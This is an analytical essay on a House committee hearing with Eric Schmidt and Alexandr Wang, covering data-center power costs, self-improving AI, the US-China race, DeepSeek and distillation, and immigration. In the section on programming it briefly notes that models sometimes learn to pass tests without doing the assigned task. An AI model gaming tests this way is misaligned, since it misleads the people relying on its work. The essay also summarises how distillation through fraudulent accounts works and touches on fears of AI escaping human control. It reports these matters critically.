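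Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez worried that households would pay more directly, by covering the cost of infrastructure built for data centers. When a utility builds a substation or a line, state regulators usually let it recover the money, plus a profit, from its customers. Castor submitted a Harvard Law School report casting doubt on utilities' assurances that data centers' costs stay off other people's bills, partly because many of the contracts are secret. Ocasio-Cortez said some New York families were already paying $1,200 a month, and objected to making them help pay for infrastructure that private companies would own. When she asked Turk whether the costs of AI's growing energy use would reach people's bills, he said, "That is exactly right."

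Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, asked Schmidt whether keeping the tax credits was the most important thing Congress could do about prices. Schmidt said, "I want more supply." He added that Congress should encourage competition at every level rather than set prices.

More supply lowers the price of generating power if it grows faster than demand. But an electricity bill also covers the wires, which are a monopoly almost everywhere, and competition among power plants does not determine who pays for a new substation. Schmidt had told Balderson earlier that Google had built its own substations in Ohio, but he did not suggest requiring other companies to do the same.

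Data centers can lower bills because they help pay for a grid that everyone uses. For example, if a utility spends $1 billion a year on its network and sells 10 terawatt-hours, each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of network costs. Suppose a data center then buys another 2 terawatt-hours. The charge falls to 9.2 cents if connecting it adds $100 million a year, but rises to 11.7 cents for every household if connecting it adds $400 million. Republicans on the committee have since made lower bills a goal. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Energy Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Meeting Growing Power Demand While Protecting Ratepayers* quotes Robert Latta as saying it was vital to ensure that new data centers lower costs.

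The evidence so far is mixed. Berkeley Lab and the consulting firm Brattle found that from 2019 to 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, but that was mostly before the shortage. PJM, whose territory includes Ohio, uses auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available in a future year. The price rose from $29 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $329 for the year beginning in June 2026, and PJM's independent monitor named data centers as the main reason. If its utility passes on the full price, a household that draws 3 kilowatts when demand peaks would go from paying about $32 a year to about $360.

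High prices are supposed to attract the new supply that Schmidt wanted. But turbines and grid connections take years to get, so customers may pay those prices for a long time before the supply arrives.

In July 2025, Ohio regulators required large new data centers served by AEP Ohio, the Columbus area's utility, to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they request, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. The rule keeps other customers from paying for lines to data centers that never open or use much less power than planned. After it took effect, the total demand from projects seeking connections from AEP Ohio fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW.

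## Self-improving AI, DeepSeek and the race with China

Schmidt wanted power plants built quickly because he thought the United States was in a race that it could lose for good. He never set out the whole argument in one place. He explained in his prepared statement how AI might improve itself, and at the hearing he told Randy Weber why a small lead would then matter so much. Put together, the argument has four steps:

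1. In mathematics and programming, AI can check its own work, so it can learn from that work without human help.
2. Learning of this kind speeds up progress until AI surpasses humans.
3. When progress is that fast, a country six months behind cannot catch up.
4. The first country to reach superintelligence therefore changes the global balance of power.

### How AI could teach itself

Schmidt called the first step "recursive self-learning", a term he did not use at the hearing. He wrote that AI systems would train themselves on data they had generated, "relying only on electricity to advance". He singled out mathematics and programming because, unlike biology, they do not depend on physical experiments.

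Mathematics fits his description best. A model writes many attempted proofs in a formal language such as Lean, and an ordinary computer program checks every step. Developers then train the model on the proofs that pass, which prepares it for harder theorems in the next round. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system this way. In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

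Programming is harder to check. A computer can test a program, but tests catch only the mistakes someone thought to test for, and models sometimes learn to pass tests without doing the task they were given. Improvements to AI itself are even harder to check. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train a model with it, which takes chips, electricity and time.

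AI could therefore become superhuman at proving theorems without becoming much better at designing its successor. Schmidt expected combining mathematical tools with language models to extend the gains to physics, economics and other fields, but he did not explain why.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Weber asked what would happen if China had better AI. Schmidt told him to imagine two competitors, one six months ahead. He said six months sounds like very little, but catching up is almost impossible "if the slope of innovation is near vertical".

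Faster progress makes the same lead more valuable. If some measure of AI's ability doubles every year, a country six months ahead has about 1.4 times its rival's ability. If it doubles every month, the leader has 64 times as much. In both cases, though, the rival reaches the leader's present level six months later. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses those months to do something its rival cannot undo, or has enough extra chips to keep pulling away.

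The argument also assumes that progress keeps accelerating, since a rival can catch up if it levels off. It assumes that copying is slow, since a stolen or imitated model could quickly erase the lead. And it assumes that the leader can control what it builds. Schmidt himself had doubts about this, warning in his prepared statement of unpredictable "emergent behavior" and saying he wanted to ensure that humans stayed in control.

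At the hearing, Schmidt described how a country might use its lead in AI. He told Guthrie that a war over Taiwan would be fought by swarms of intelligent drones, and that AI might find software flaws no one could anticipate. He told Gary Palmer that within five years China would be able to mount cyberattacks that America couldn't defend against, but gave no evidence for the date. These are good reasons to fear falling behind, but they don't show that the leader could dominate a country that still had nuclear missiles on submarines.

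Schmidt also said he was much more worried about superintelligence than about Taiwan. The two concerns are connected, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and a war there could end the United States' lead in computing.

### His forecasts since the hearing

Schmidt told the committee that within a year the industry would build AI mathematicians as good as top graduate students, which was about right. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. A harder test, *First Proof*, followed in February 2026 with ten questions from mathematicians' own unpublished research. Most of the experts who assessed the answers from Google DeepMind's Aletheia system judged six correct.

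By the end of 2026, his forecast looked cautious. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The same month, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Its AI system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026). *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) reported that Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had understood it.

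These results support what Schmidt wrote about checking proofs. They are not examples of recursive self-learning, because solving a problem does not by itself improve a model. A person or system still has to train the model on the solution.

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, an independent evaluator that examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up.

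That supports Schmidt's expectation of faster progress, but METR's estimate is about AI that helps researchers, not AI that improves itself unaided. As long as people choose the research questions and decide what to train, their time and judgment limit the pace. If each system designed and trained the next, progress could speed up until chips or ideas ran short. A doubling of the pace is also far from a vertical slope. It would make a six-month lead worth as much as a one-year lead was before.

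Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that releasing it could speed up other developers. This suggests the company does not think copying is slow.

It is too early to judge Schmidt's other dates. He said some people expected human-level AI in three to four years (2028 or 2029), and that the industry believed superintelligence "could occur within a decade". He sounded surer when Guthrie questioned him, saying that everyone in the room would live to see it. Broadband Breakfast's *Schmidt Warns Congress* (2025) paraphrased the cautious version and quoted the confident one.

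### DeepSeek and distillation

Schmidt's account of DeepSeek also casts doubt on whether copying is slow. He told the committee that nobody had expected the Chinese company's success and that its AI was now on par with some of the top models. In his prepared statement, he called its DeepSeek-V3 model a sign that China was moving beyond imitation to become "a true innovator".

But Schmidt also suspected Chinese companies of copying. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, worried that they had trained their models by misusing American AI services. Schmidt said there was "lots of evidence" that they had done this through distillation, but added that "we don't really know".

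To distill a model, a company sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than working out how to produce such good answers from scratch. It is also hard to stop, because each question can look like one from an ordinary customer.

Anthropic (2026), in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges, less than 1 percent, to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and the number of exchanges does not show how much their models gained. In a 2025 *Nature* paper on its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek denied having copied reasoning examples from OpenAI but acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages that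 included AI-generated text.

Even if DeepSeek copied from other models, it also innovated. It published designs that reduce the memory and computation a large model needs, which it could not have got by asking a chatbot questions. Schmidt's prepared statement also cited Manus as an example of China's progress, but Manus is a less convincing example because its AI agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, relied heavily on Claude, an American model.

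### How far behind China is

Alexandr Wang told Mariannette Miller-Meeks, an Iowa Republican on the committee, that the United States was ahead in computing power and "probably on par" in algorithms, but that China had an "immeasurable lead" in data.

Schmidt's remarks about computing were well founded. American export controls, which he praised, had kept China from buying the best AI chips. In December 2025 Trump weakened America's advantage in computing by agreeing to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an older but still powerful chip.

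Wang's claim about data is more doubtful. He attributed China's lead in data to its surveillance programs and facial recognition, but surveillance footage does little to teach a language model to write code or prove theorems. His company also sold training data, so he stood to gain if Congress treated data as America's main weakness. Jennifer McClellan, a Virginia Democrat, still repeated his comparison as fact.

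Testing finished models avoids some of these problems. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing office, reported that DeepSeek's best model trailed the best American ones on almost every benchmark it used. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity.

Chinese companies have since stayed close. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. It was the best open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

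Chinese companies have therefore stayed within months of the leaders even as progress accelerated, which counts against the idea that a six-month lead is already decisive. But these comparisons leave out the stronger models that leading American laboratories have not released. Schmidt's argument is strongest if a company keeps its best system private. Competitors could not distill that system without access to its outputs, so the company could build a longer lead.

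Schmidt told Bilirakis that Chinese open-weight models were free, spread easily and would be very hard to regulate. He was right about that, but he overstated it when he said people "can see how they work". Anyone can inspect the models' parameters, but even experts can only partly interpret these billions of numbers, and developers seldom release the training data.

In his prepared statement, Schmidt said he wanted the West to lead in open models too. By Raschka's calculation it does not, because the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models, twice as far behind as the Chinese model Kimi.

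### "More offense"

Schmidt told Bilirakis that the best answer to Chinese competition was "more offense, not more defense", by which he meant investing to stay ahead. Offense alone does not solve distillation, because improving American models also gives competitors better models to copy. The strategy works only if American companies improve their models faster than others can imitate them.

Schmidt thought the United States would need talented immigrants to beat China in AI. Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, pointed out that seven of the eight people who wrote Google's transformer paper were immigrants and the eighth was a grandson of refugees. Schmidt said that in London the week before, he had heard about people leaving American AI companies because they could no longer work in the United States. Auchincloss then asked whether America could beat China in AI if Trump's attitude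 to immigrants and universities persisted, and Schmidt said no.

His national security commission had found that key papers often had Chinese-born authors. If those researchers went to China, he said, leadership in AI would move with them.

In September 2025 Trump made immigration harder for skilled workers by imposing a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visa petitions. American companies still had the best models in December 2026, so Schmidt's "No" looks too strong for now. But a student the country turns away today might have taken another five or ten years to make an important discovery.

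Schmidt told Greg Landsman that China led in quantum technology because a physicist, whom he did not name, had not been allowed to stay in America. The story does not fit Pan Jianwei, who leads China's best-known quantum program, since he earned his doctorate in Vienna and later worked in Germany. A better example is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. The United States deported him in 1955 after years of suspicion, and he went on to lead China's missile program.

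Schmidt objected to the administration's plan to limit payments for universities' indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, to 15 percent of a grant's direct costs. For a university with a 60 percent rate, the limit would reduce the payment on $1 million in direct costs from $600,000 to $150,000. Schmidt told Lori Trahan that the damage to American research would harm the country for 50 years, and said the government should deal with any problem programs individually. Federal courts have blocked the limit for grants from the National Institutes of Health.

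Schmidt preferred light regulation partly because he trusted American companies. He told Robert Latta that they were working very hard to keep their models safe and that he belonged to a group that discussed safety informally every week. For the classified work on China, he had in mind something like the existing AI safety institutes.

The government has since moved partway toward that. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to evaluate foreign models as well as American ones. American companies' agreements with the center are voluntary, which doesn't address Turk's objection that companies want to make a profit and lack the government's expertise in weapons. The race strengthens his case for compulsory testing, because a company that fears falling six months behind has more reason to cut its tests short.

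Schmidt supported some firmer rules. He told Raul Ruiz that the minimum age in the law on children's online privacy should rise from 13 to 16, and in his prepared statement he raised the possibility of liability rules for extreme cases. Kim Schrier, the last member to question him, asked him to write to her about what guardrails AI needed, and he promised he would. In the hearing record's table of contents, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce lists five pages of his written answers but not whose questions he answered.

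### What winning would mean

Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, said the Manhattan Project's goal was a bomb and asked what would count as winning in AI. Wang replied that AI could help the economy, science and the military. When Bentz asked for his best argument to the public, Wang said that if China got ahead, authoritarian regimes could "effectively take over the world". Bentz still found the goal less clear than he would like.

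Schmidt said that in five to ten years every American would have an Einstein in their pocket. "What if that Einstein is a Chinese one?" he asked. That is a good reason to want American products to succeed, but people in both countries could have such an assistant at the same time. The race can have a final winner only if superintelligence gives the first country to build it a power that it can deny to everyone else.

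A month before the hearing, Schmidt and Wang had warned that trying to build superintelligence first could be dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which they wrote with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that if one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, by bombing its data centers. The three men called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and hoped that the threat would deter anyone from trying. They opposed an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it would provoke China.

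Neither man mentioned the paper at the hearing, and its argument is hard to reconcile with Schmidt's statement that it was "crucial that America get there first". The paper did call for the United States to compete, for example by making more chips and drones at home. Schmidt could say that keeping a steady lead is different from racing for dominance. But China might not see the difference if it saw America building 10 GW data centers and heard Schmidt explain their purpose.

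Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the comparison between AI deterrence and nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A country can see a missile launch, but it may not know how close a rival is to superintelligence, or whether destroying a data center would set the rival back for long. Attacking too early could start a war needlessly.

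Four months after the hearing, Schmidt was less focused on superintelligence. In the New York Times essay *Silicon Valley Is Drifting Out of Touch With the Rest of America* (2025), he and Selina Xu wrote that no one knew how soon human-level AI (AGI) would arrive. They worried that America's fixation on it would let China get ahead in using existing AI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He found little evidence that China's government was racing to build superintelligence, and warned that American talk of a race could help start one. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits his view, since its main targets are for how widely people and businesses use AI.

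The best reply is that China's plans could change quickly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and the government could put far more resources behind that goal after a breakthrough. The chips and expertise that China acquires for everyday uses would help it catch up.

Critics can answer that this is a reason to negotiate before a breakthrough, while neither side has much to give up. A race also leaves less time for safety work, and a system that its makers could not control would endanger both countries. Schmidt partly agreed, writing in his prepared statement that dialogue with China "remains crucial" for dealing with shared dangers such as bioterrorism and accidental escalation. He did not repeat that at the hearing, and no one asked him about it.
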